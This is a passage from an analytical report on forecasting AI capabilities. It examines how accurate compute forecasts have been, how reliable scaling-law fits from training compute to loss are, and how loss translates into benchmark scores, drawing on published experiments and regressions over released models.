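The forecast of the world's stock was accurate partly because two errors offset each other. Dean put the stock at 8.5 million at the end of 2024 and expected it to grow about 2.1-fold in 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that the stock had tripled that year to 20 million, which implies a starting point of about 6.7 million. Dean's starting point was therefore about 27% too high and the growth factor about 30% too low. The error in growth may matter more in later years. Dean projected 40 million for the end of 2026, while 2.6-fold growth from 20 million would give 52 million.

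Dean also predicted the leading developer's position well. He forecast that it would have 9% of the world's chips during the training run of late 2025, and OpenAI's 1.74 million chips are 8.7% of the 20 million sold. His forecast of $40 billion in compute costs for 2026 was somewhat low, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion.

To estimate the size of the largest training run, Dean assumed that 40% of the leader's compute went to training runs, which at 30% utilisation over eight months gives 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times the size of Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed as the largest known run in July 2026, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Replacing 40% with 5% (half of compute for research, and 10% of that for final runs) lowers Dean's figure to 5 × 10²⁶. The exact match is a coincidence, but changing that one fraction is enough to account for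 the whole gap.

The test has two weaknesses. Epoch AI has little data on closed models since early 2025, so there may be a larger run that only its developer knows about. Dean's 40% may also include large runs that a developer completes but never releases, which Denain and Wu count as research. Even if the largest run were three times the size of Grok 4, the forecast would still be too high by a factor of 2.7, whereas the forecast of the world's chip stock was off by about 10%. Dean had described the sections on chip production and distribution as "uncertain but informed" and the section on how a developer uses its compute as "a best guess not an informed forecast".

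## From training compute to loss: evidence from controlled training runs

Forecasters have much better evidence for the next step, from training compute to pretraining loss, than for the share of a company's chips that goes to one run. Researchers can train hundreds of small models, gradually vary their size and data, and record the loss of each.

### Two formulas

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. The models learned from up to 23 billion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Loss fell as a power of each input, as long as the other inputs were not the bottleneck:

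L = (N₀/N)^0.076

L = (D₀/D)^0.095

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and C the training compute. The constants N₀, D₀ and C₀ mark the scale at which each formula gives a loss of one. Compute is roughly 6ND, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The third formula assumes that the developer divides compute optimally between model size and data. In that formula, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of 11%, however large the compute already is. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten before the loss reached zero, but they saw no sign of flattening in their data.

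Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and used a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal model of the text. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. Hoffmann's estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. If the developer divides compute optimally between model size and training, both penalties shrink together, and their sum, the reducible loss, falls as a power of compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives the exponent as αβ/(α + β). With Hoffmann's unrounded values, the exponent is 0.155, so ten times as much compute removes 30% of the reducible loss.

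Kaplan's exponent of 0.050 and Hoffmann's of 0.155 are not directly comparable, because Kaplan's applies to the whole loss and Hoffmann's only to the part above the floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed the literature and found that nearly all studies report about 0.05 when they fit no floor. With a floor, the elasticity of the whole loss shrinks as compute grows. In a 2024 re-fit of Hoffmann's data, with a floor of 1.82 and an exponent of 0.178, that elasticity is 0.05 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 0.013 at 10²⁴ and 0.006 at 10²⁶. Extending Kaplan's formula from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP predicts a 21% fall in loss, while the re-fitted formula predicts 4%.

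### What a flat curve does to errors

The worked example earlier in the chain ended with an error of 0.82 OOM in effective compute, a factor of 6.6. On the re-fitted curve, the loss at 10²⁵ FLOP is 1.91. The loss would be 1.88 if compute were 6.6 times higher than forecast and 1.95 if it were 6.6 times lower, a change of 2% at most.

Estimating compute from loss, by contrast, enlarges errors because the curve is flat. If an analyst misjudges a target loss by 1%, the estimate of the compute needed to reach it is wrong by a factor of 1.3 at 10²¹ FLOP. At 10²⁶ FLOP, where the reducible loss is only 0.06, the estimate is wrong by a factor of four to seven. A loss forecast that is within 1% is therefore less informative the closer a model is to the floor.

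### Forecasts of larger runs

In the best-known success, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the formula L = aC^b + c to small models and used it to predict GPT-4's loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and the report calls it highly accurate. The report says the small models used "at most 10,000x less compute". *Logarithmic-time Schedules* takes this to mean that none of them used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but the phrase could also mean that only the smallest used that little.

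More recently, the open-source project Marin published its forecast before training its largest Delphi model, with 25 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOP of training compute. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for a smaller model in the same series, the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a formula like Hoffmann's to models of particle-physics data, then trained five larger models to check it. *InfoLaw* (2026) predicted the loss of language models with up to 7 billion parameters, including some trained on mixtures of good and poor text that were not used in the fit. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reused 245 of Hoffmann's runs, fitting formulas to the 221 models with at most 4 billion parameters and predicting the loss of the 24 larger ones. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted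 models of 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted the loss of models of up to 600 million, including some trained on the same text 64 times.

| Test | Reach of the forecast | Error in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Marin | 300 times the compute | Under 0.2% |
| *Predict before you train* | Up to 113 times the compute | 0.26% on average, 0.66% at most |
| *InfoLaw* | Larger models and new data mixtures | 0.15% on average, 0.96% at most |
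| *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* | Models above 4 billion parameters | 1.34% with a power law, 0.79% with a curved formula |
| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | 2 to 20 times the model size | About 8%, against 5% for the models in the fit |

Marin's test is the most convincing because nobody could adjust the forecast afterwards. An error of 0.2% is also small in terms of compute, equivalent to a change of about 11% on the re-fitted curve at 10²³ FLOP.

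Allowing for curvature cut the error on Hoffmann's own runs by two-fifths, which suggests that a straight power law is slightly the wrong shape. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed some curvature in their data and warned of significant uncertainty when extrapolating over many orders of magnitude. The 8% error in the last row comes from small models whose loss changes a lot with scale, so it isn't a fair estimate for the largest runs. However, it does cover training on repeated data, which Hoffmann's formula leaves out. All of Hoffmann's models were trained on less than one full pass through their dataset, and the formula treats every token as new. By Hoffmann's estimates, a run of 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 216 trillion tokens. A developer without that much text would have to repeat some of it or generate more, and the loss would then differ from the formula's prediction.

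In all of these tests, the researchers trained the small and large models with similar methods and within a short time of each other, but a forecast for 2030 must apply the curve to methods that don't exist yet.

### Kaplan's balance of size and data

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models. In their formula, the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model more than five times as large on not quite twice as many tokens. Many developers followed a similar approach. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

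Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the difference from Kaplan's result partly to how Kaplan's team had measured shorter runs. During training, a schedule gradually reduces the size of the adjustments to a model's parameters. Kaplan's team used one schedule length for all models and read off the losses at intermediate points, where the adjustments were still too large. This made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's, many with under 100 million parameters.

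To test their recommendation, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher. On the re-fitted curve, Gopher's unbalanced split raised its loss by as much as halving its compute would have. If developers had kept following the old rule, the penalty would have grown, because data would have become the bottleneck and the reducible loss would eventually have fallen with an exponent of about 0.10 instead of 0.18.

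An error range calculated from the scatter of Kaplan's data would not have covered this mistake, because the measurements were precise and the flaw was in the experiment's design. To allow for such structural errors, a forecaster has to widen the statistical interval, probably by more on the low-loss side. Developers adopt better recipes and ignore worse ones, so future models' losses are more likely to fall below an old curve than above it, unless good data run out.

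### Hoffmann's error bars

The Chinchilla paper had its own statistical flaw. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance in three ways. The third, fitting the full formula, gave an exponent of 0.46 for model size, with an interval from 0.454 to 0.455. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this fit. Without the original data, they recovered 245 runs from a chart in the paper, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. After excluding five outliers, they fitted the same formula and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

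Their 80% interval for the balance was about 50 times as wide as Hoffmann's. Since intervals shrink with the square root of the number of observations, the original precision would have required some 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500. One of the lead authors later explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors of all runs instead of adding them up. The result was so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit. The team estimated their interval by repeating the fit on random subsets of the data, and each repetition also stopped early, so the answers barely moved from their starting values and looked precise.

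The faulty fit recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the two other methods, the re-fit, and Chinchilla itself were all near 20. The practical advice therefore still held, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found. The faulty fit distorts long-range forecasts more. Below is the loss each fit predicts if the developer divides compute as that fit recommends.

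| Training compute | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 2.295 | 2.306 | 0.4% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.900 | 1.960 | 3.1% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.838 | 1.912 | 4.0% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.795 | 1.880 | 4.8% |

The two fits predict nearly the same loss at 10²¹ FLOP, within the range of the experiments, but their predictions differ by almost 5% at 10²⁶. Hoffmann's curve reaches a loss of 1.88 at about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around 50 times less compute than the re-fitted curve requires. Hoffmann's curve falls below 1.82 at about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the re-fitted curve stays above 1.82 at any amount of compute.

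The worked example assumed an elasticity of 0.15 with an error of 0.02, which is about the difference between the two fits (0.155 and 0.178). But the example did not allow for uncertainty in the loss floor, which Besiroglu and colleagues estimate with a standard error of 0.03. That is about half the reducible loss remaining at 10²⁶ FLOP in their fit, so forecasts of reducible loss for the largest runs should have considerably wider intervals.

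### Different curves that fit equally well

Fixing the program does not fully solve this problem, because different curves may fit the data equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs. For each set, they then searched for other values of the five numbers that fitted at least as well, and extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The most pessimistic curves required 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic ones to reach the same loss, a difference of 1.1 to 2.2 OOMs.

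Part of the range came from poor searches for the best-fitting curve. The standard procedure tries many starting points and keeps the best result, and its errors were 2% to 180% above the true minimum. But in an artificial example, two curves with errors within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75.

These ranges show the extremes, not the likely error, and they leave out the noise from having only one run at each scale. One of the four datasets comes from Marin's Delphi models, for which a single forecast over the same distance had come within 0.2%, but that accuracy does not prove that the data had ruled out the alternatives. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains why the curves spread apart. Error in the exponent has a larger effect farther from the data, and uncertainty about the floor is tied to uncertainty about the slope. A lower floor with a gentler slope can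 fit the same small runs, so those runs cannot show which fit is right. A larger run would help to settle this, which is why a developer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars tests its forecast at intermediate scales.

### Methods that move the curve

Better methods move the curve because algorithmic efficiency, g, multiplies compute in the formula:

L = E + K(gC)^−γ

K sets the height of the curve and γ is the exponent of reducible loss.

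Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated g for programs that recognise objects in photographs. They set the fixed level of performance at that of AlexNet, a 2012 model whose five best guesses included the right answer for 79.1% of images. They retrained later designs from public code, counted the passes through the training images that each needed to match AlexNet, and multiplied the number of images processed by the operations per image. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per pass. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of 1.7 a year, an estimate Cotra drew on for the 2020 forecast.

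The measured gain in efficiency depended partly on choices unrelated to progress. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through the images but was within 0.4% of its final accuracy after 62. If the original team had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Smoothing the training schedule of the later models often increased their measured efficiency two- to fourfold. Progress was also faster in Go and machine translation than in image recognition, so Hernandez and Brown were unsure how far the trend extended to other tasks.

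Their method measures how efficiently researchers can match an old result. The GPT-2 comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite is of this type, and its 700-fold gain is equivalent to about 2.5 times a year. This rate may not apply to frontier models, because researchers who are catching up already know that the goal is reachable and can tune a small model to one target. Methods may also help more at one scale than another, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

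Hernandez and Brown also describe a way to estimate efficiency at the frontier, where retraining an old design would cost too much. The analyst extends the old design's scaling law to today's loss and reads off the compute the design would have needed. Because the curve is flat, small errors in loss become large errors in compute. On the re-fitted curve at 10²⁵ FLOP, a method that lowers loss by 1% counts as a 3.6-fold gain in efficiency, but a difference of that size could also come from different test text or cleaner data. Uncertainty about the old curve's slope and floor adds to the error in the estimate.

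### Comparing the two errors

The estimates of algorithmic progress above range from 1.5 times a year, for small runs, to 3.5 times a year, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. The largest training runs grow fivefold a year, so the 300-fold increase that Mlodozeniec and Frei examined would take about three and a half years. Over that time, the gap between 1.5 and 3.5 compounds to 1.3 OOMs of effective compute. This is similar to the 1.1 to 2.2 OOMs between equally good curves, but far larger than the error of about 0.05 OOM in Marin's forecast.

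Part of the disagreement about efficiency does not affect a forecast of loss. If better methods lower the reducible loss at fixed compute by s OOMs a year, an analyst divides by the exponent γ to get an efficiency gain of s/γ. When a forecaster later multiplies by the same γ, the exponent cancels and the forecast loss again falls by s a year, even if γ was wrong. The cancellation fails if the forecaster takes the efficiency gain from one source and the exponent from another. Using Hoffmann's exponent for one step and the re-fitted one for the other would misstate the effect of better methods by about 15%. The cancellation also does not remove errors from applying a gain measured on small models or old targets to the frontier.

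The two errors also differ in how forecasters can reduce them. Each larger run adds a data point to the scaling law and leaves less distance to extrapolate, but no experiment today can measure the training methods of 2030. Kaplan's curve was out of date a little over two years after publication because researchers had found a better way to train.

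## From loss to benchmark scores: experiments on controlled model families

Developers can often predict the pretraining loss of a larger model to within about 1%, but its score on a particular test is much harder to predict. The loss is an average over a vast amount of ordinary text, while a test score depends on a few hundred or a few thousand specific answers, each usually marked right or wrong.

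### Why a smooth loss can produce an erratic score

For a single question, a model's loss ℓ on the correct answer and the probability p that it gives that answer are two forms of the same number:

p = e^(−ℓ)

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that ℓ is not the pretraining loss, because some texts are easier to predict than others. If the training text contains nothing like the question, the loss on the answer may also depend on factors other than the pretraining loss, such as model size.

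Marking adds a second distortion. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is correct. A model with an average loss of 0.5 per token gets the whole answer right about 0.7% of the time, which is e^(−5). At a loss of 0.25 it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 0.1 it succeeds 37% of the time. The loss falls gradually, but the score stays near zero and then climbs steeply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which a hidden score z rises steadily with the logarithm of scale s:

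z = a log s + b

If the benchmark reports only whether z exceeds a threshold, the score jumps from 0 to 1 at one point, although nothing unusual happens to z there.

### An experiment on individual questions

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions through each step of scoring. They used twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and five families of open models: Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360. Models in a family have similar designs and differ mainly in size or in how much text they were trained on. Pythia's sizes, for example, run from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For each question, the team calculated the correlation between score and training compute across the models in a family. A correlation of 1 means that the models rank in the same order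 by score as by compute, and 0 means that the two are unrelated.

These are the results for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions:

| Stage | What the analyst calculates | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, out of everything the model could write | About 90% |
| Probability | The same, without the logarithm | About 90% |
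| Probability among the choices | The correct answer's probability divided by the total for all the choices offered | About 40% |
| Accuracy | 1 if the correct answer has the highest probability of the choices, otherwise 0 | Fewer still |

Removing the logarithm makes no difference because it leaves the ranking of the models unchanged. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. Across benchmarks, families and ways of summarising the results, the stages were in this order at least 82% of the time under each of the three correlation measures the team used.

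Most of the error enters the forecast when the analyst restricts the probability to the available choices, because this step brings in the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-choice question a probability of 0.4. If the three wrong answers share the remaining 0.6 evenly, each has a probability of 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If one wrong answer has all of the remaining 0.6, the model answers incorrectly.

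The next table shows the probabilities that three models of increasing size give to the four choices in an invented question. Each model's probabilities add up to less than 1 because it can also write something that is not among the choices.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong answer | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
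| Probability of the other two together | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 2.30 | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| Correct answer's share among the choices | 50% | 40% | 74% |
| Mark | Right | Wrong | Right |

The correct answer's probability doubles at each step, so its loss falls by 0.69. The medium model still gets the question wrong because the probability of one wrong answer has risen even faster. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect choices usually rise together as compute grows, but that for a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by many orders of magnitude.

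They argue that these shifts do not cancel out over a whole benchmark. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes whether the model gets the question right only if one of them was competing with the correct answer, so gains and losses need not balance. A forecaster would therefore want a scaling law for the probability of every wrong answer to every question, and nobody has shown that such laws can be extrapolated.

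Part of the final drop, from probability to accuracy, occurs because models tie when each answer is scored only as right or wrong. If only the largest of eight models answers a question correctly, accuracy never falls as compute grows, but the rank correlation between the two is only 0.58. Ties do not explain the earlier drop from 90% to 40%, because the probability among the choices is a continuous measure. Correlations also do not measure forecast error. The team did not fit curves to small models and test them on larger ones, and they studied only multiple-choice tests.

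### The dispute over sudden abilities

Erratic scores matter most when models seem to acquire an ability all at once. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They argued that extrapolating from small models would not have predicted such abilities, because scores stay near chance up to some scale and then rise well above chance. If Wei and colleagues are right, forecasters have no trend to extend until the jump has happened.

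Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric may create the jump. Accuracy and exact match give no credit for partial progress. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the same models improve smoothly and predictably on continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigns to each token.

To test this reply, Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of twelve test sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese examination set C-Eval, and the mathematical word problems of GSM8K in English and in Chinese), models of every size scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The same threshold appeared when the team repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval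 with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities.

The Brier score also improved somewhat before the threshold, which partly supports the other side. Du and colleagues discount this because a better Brier score does not always mean better performance on the task. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as progress, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that the answer varies from task to task.

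Later work gives the threshold some support. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), small models of several sizes learned to recall and continue sequences. In one test, models of every size jumped in ability at a loss of about 0.065. In another, the smallest model jumped at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others, which again jumped at similar losses. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), some jumps persist under continuous measures. For example, training runs that differ only in their random starting points can split into a group that has the ability and a group that lacks it.

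Nobody knows the loss threshold for a new test until some model has crossed it. Even a known threshold would give a forecaster only a rough estimate of the compute needed, because loss changes slowly with compute. On the re-fitted Chinchilla curve, a loss of 2.3 takes about 10²¹ FLOP and a loss of 2.1 about 2 × 10²² FLOP, so a threshold of 2.2 ± 0.1 would cover a 20-fold range of compute. These figures are only illustrative, since Du's training text and tokens differ from those behind the Chinchilla curve.

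### Forecasts checked against larger models

Averaging over many tests makes scores easier to predict. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. They fitted one curve from compute to loss L, and another from loss to the average error rate over 17 tests:

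error rate = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Here ε, k and γ are fitted constants. Combining the two curves gave a forecast of the largest model's results from runs that used a twentieth of its compute. The forecast of the average error rate was off by 0.05% of its value when the model was trained on RedPajama, 0.14% on C4 and 2.94% on RefinedWeb. Forecasts for individual tests were off by 2% to 82%.

The 0.05% error was probably lucky. The four single-test errors that Gadre and colleagues list for RedPajama lie between 5% and 26%, and averaging 17 independent errors of that size would leave an error of about 3% or 4%. The forecast for a smaller model trained on far more text missed by 3.6%. The result also depended on a single run, since leaving the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second fit raised the error to 10.64%. The choice of tests helped as well, because the team kept only those on which some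 small models already scored at least ten points above guessing. This excludes many tests on which an ability might appear suddenly, although the team reports that adding harder tests did not overturn its findings.

Methods that predict loss from compute and then score from loss are called *two-stage*. In 2024 Yangyi Chen and colleagues proposed one for individual benchmarks that uses the pretraining loss as its middle step. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) instead uses the loss on the test's correct answers.

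Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), at ByteDance, tested the method that uses pretraining loss in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*. They trained nine models with the same design and training text, and used the eight smaller ones to predict the scores of the largest, a 70-billion-parameter model. The two-stage forecast was off by an average of 5.3 percentage points across eight benchmarks, and by 9.4 points on GSM8K.

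Xu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the assumption that equal loss means equal scores. On C-Eval, smaller models could outscore larger ones that had reached the same loss. On GSM8K, models with the same loss scored differently depending on their learning-rate schedule. Du and colleagues, by contrast, had found that their small and large models followed the same curve. But they noticed that early in its training LLaMA-65B, the largest of the Meta models they examined, did worse than smaller models at equal loss. They suspected that smoothing in the published charts had caused this, but it matches what Xu and colleagues saw on C-Eval.

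A single curve also fails because the questions in a benchmark differ in difficulty. Suppose a model's losses on the correct answers to two questions are 0.1 and 3.0. It gets the first right 90% of the time and the second 5% of the time, for an average score of 48%. Applying the same conversion to the average loss, 1.55, gives 21%.

Xu and colleagues therefore sorted the questions into groups of similar difficulty. Each small model answered every question 100 times, and an algorithm grouped the questions whose success rates rose with model size in a similar way. For each group, the team fitted this curve:

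score = g + (1 − g)·e^(−aC^(−b) − c)

C is training compute, g is the score from guessing, a and b set how fast the score rises, and c lowers the maximum score, for instance when some questions are ambiguous. They dropped the groups whose curves were too flat or unreliable to extend, and extended the rest to the size of the large model. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, 53% of the questions remained. They then used results from existing models to convert the score on the remaining questions into a score on the whole benchmark. The average error fell to 1.55 points and the largest to 2.68.

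The method's final conversion relies on existing models, which can be as large as the target; one of those used had 72 billion parameters. A developer training a model larger than any before it would have no existing models of that size to use. The result also depends on how the algorithm groups the questions. With ordinary k-means grouping, the average error was 3.06 points, about the same as for a simple curve fitted directly to scores. For a model of a different design, which uses only part of its parameters for each token, the average error was 3.11 points and the largest was 8.11.

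Forecasters can also skip loss altogether. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), at Apple, fitted a direct link from training compute C to accuracy Q:

−ln Q = A/C^α

A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the team first rescaled Q so that random guessing scored zero. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted results for runs up to 6.7 times larger.

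| Method | Largest model predicted | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, average of 17 tests (Gadre and colleagues) | 6.9 billion parameters | 0.05–2.94% of the error rate |
| Two-stage, single tests (Gadre and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 2–82% of the error rate |
| Two-stage through pretraining loss (tested by Xu and colleagues) | 70 billion | 5.3 points |
| Direct exponential curve (tested by Xu and colleagues) | 70 billion | 3.1 points |
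| Grouping by difficulty (Xu and colleagues) | 70 billion | 1.6 points |
| Two-stage through loss on the answers (tested by Krajewski and colleagues) | 17 billion | 4.4–4.7 points |
| Direct power law (Krajewski and colleagues) | 17 billion | 1.5 points |

Krajewski and colleagues blame the two-stage errors on compounding, in which the second stage enlarges the mistakes of the first, as a steep link does in the variance formula. But on average the two-stage curves also fitted the smaller models less closely, so part of the gap may come from the shape of the curves. In the test by Xu and colleagues, one direct curve beat the two-stage method, but two other direct methods did about as badly as the two-stage one.

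The direct method's relative error ranged from 0.6% on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 13.4% on LBPP, a programming test, and was 9.7% on GSM8K. Krajewski and colleagues left out of the fit any run that scored within five points of guessing, and they warn that the method becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from test to test.

### When the training recipe changes

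In most of these experiments, the small and large models learned from the same mixture of text. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that how training loss translates into loss on other tasks depends mainly on the choice of pretraining text. In an extreme case, Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, which consists of general web text. Scores on code and mathematics fell to the level of guessing, while the scaling on general questions held up. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) reports that curves linking one loss to another can be extended to runs about 20 times larger, and suggests that failures beyond that come from misjudging the lowest possible loss.

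*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) pooled existing data and found that straight-line laws predicting test performance from loss fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also completely change the trend. A curve might still forecast well where a straight line fits poorly, but a forecaster can't assume that a law found in one experiment will hold in another.

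Developers also put nearly every model through further training, called post-training, before they release it. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared open models before and after this stage. Models with more compute often scored lower than models with less before post-training, but the best scores rose much more consistently with compute afterward. Using one period's models, they estimated the score that only 2% of post-trained models exceed at each level of compute, then checked this line against the next period's models. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the line stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the old line at the same compute. Compute added only a modest amount of information. Averaged over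 all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points with compute and 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored it.

### Whether this is the weakest link

These results suggest that the step from loss to scores is the weakest in the chain. It is at least weaker than the previous step, from compute to loss. When Gadre and colleagues extrapolated over roughly the same distance for both, to a run using about 300 times as much compute, they predicted its loss to within 0.7% but missed its average error rate by 10.64%. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because loss changes less than error rates do, but the gap is large.

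The links before loss can be compared with the benchmark link by their shares of the final variance. The worked example in the section on how errors combine assumed a scatter of 0.8 log-odds at the benchmark link. The two-stage forecasts of the 70-billion-parameter model missed by an average of 5.3 percentage points, which implies a typical error of about 0.27 log-odds for scores near 50%. The table below uses 0.27 instead, and the estimated error of 0.43 OOM for chip performance per dollar.

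| Source of error | Typical error in the final score | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of compute (0.52 OOM) | 0.78 log-odds | 31% |
| Algorithmic efficiency (0.75 OOM) | 1.13 log-odds | 65% |
| Converting loss to a score | 0.27 log-odds | 4% |

By this measure, the conversion to scores is the smallest source of error, accounting for 25% of the variance with the assumed scatter of 0.8 log-odds. The share can be higher for a badly predicted test. An 80% miss on an error rate of 30%, about as bad as two of the HellaSwag forecasts by Gadre and colleagues, is an error of 1.0 log-odds and would make up 35% of the variance, more than the supply of compute but less than algorithmic efficiency. These shares depend on the example's invented slope of 1.5 log-odds per OOM of compute. A gentler slope would shrink the contributions of compute and efficiency but leave the conversion error unchanged.

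How far a forecast extrapolates matters more than the slope. The example forecasts five years of growth at one OOM a year, a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute. The direct curves of Krajewski and colleagues extended only 6.7 times beyond their data, and Gadre's score forecasts about 20 times. Gadre's error grew from 0.05% to 10.64% when the gap widened from 20-fold to about 300-fold, so an error measured over a short distance probably greatly understates the error of a five-year forecast.

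All these figures also come from tests on which small models already scored above chance. If every existing model scores at chance on a test, the forecaster has no trend to fit and no past errors to use in estimating an uncertainty range.

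## From compute to benchmark scores: regressions over released models

Controlled experiments need a series of models trained with one recipe, and few people outside the large developers can afford such a series at a useful scale. Other analysts collect released models, estimate how much compute went into each, and fit one curve of score against compute. The data cost almost nothing and cover a much wider range of compute than any single family of models, but nobody varied the compute while holding everything else fixed.

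### Fitting a curve across developers

For an open model, the analyst usually calculates compute as 6ND, from the published number of parameters and training tokens. Closed models require outside estimates. The analyst converts scores to log-odds and fits a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b·log₁₀C

Here p is the score, C is training compute, and b is the gain in log-odds for each OOM of compute. The line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to percentages. To test it, the analyst fits the line without the largest models, then compares its predictions with those models' scores. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated benchmark scores with similar curves in 2020, and David Owen did so in 2024 with public models from different families.

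The method can be tried on data from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024). *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* lists compute and scores for dozens of base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. The four sizes of Meta's original Llama were trained with between 4 × 10²² and 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP and scored between 36% and 64% on MMLU. A line fitted to these four models has a slope of 0.98 log-odds per OOM, about two-thirds of the slope in the worked example. The table shows what this line predicts for the largest model in each of the other general-purpose families on the list, provided that model used more than 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

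| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Forecast MMLU score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 69% | 70% |
| Qwen 72B | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 73% | 77% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 73% | 77% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 84% | 79% |
| Yi 34B | 6.1 × 10²³ | 66% | 76% |
| Falcon 180B | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 81% | 70% |
| BLOOM 176B | 3.9 × 10²³ | 62% | 31% |

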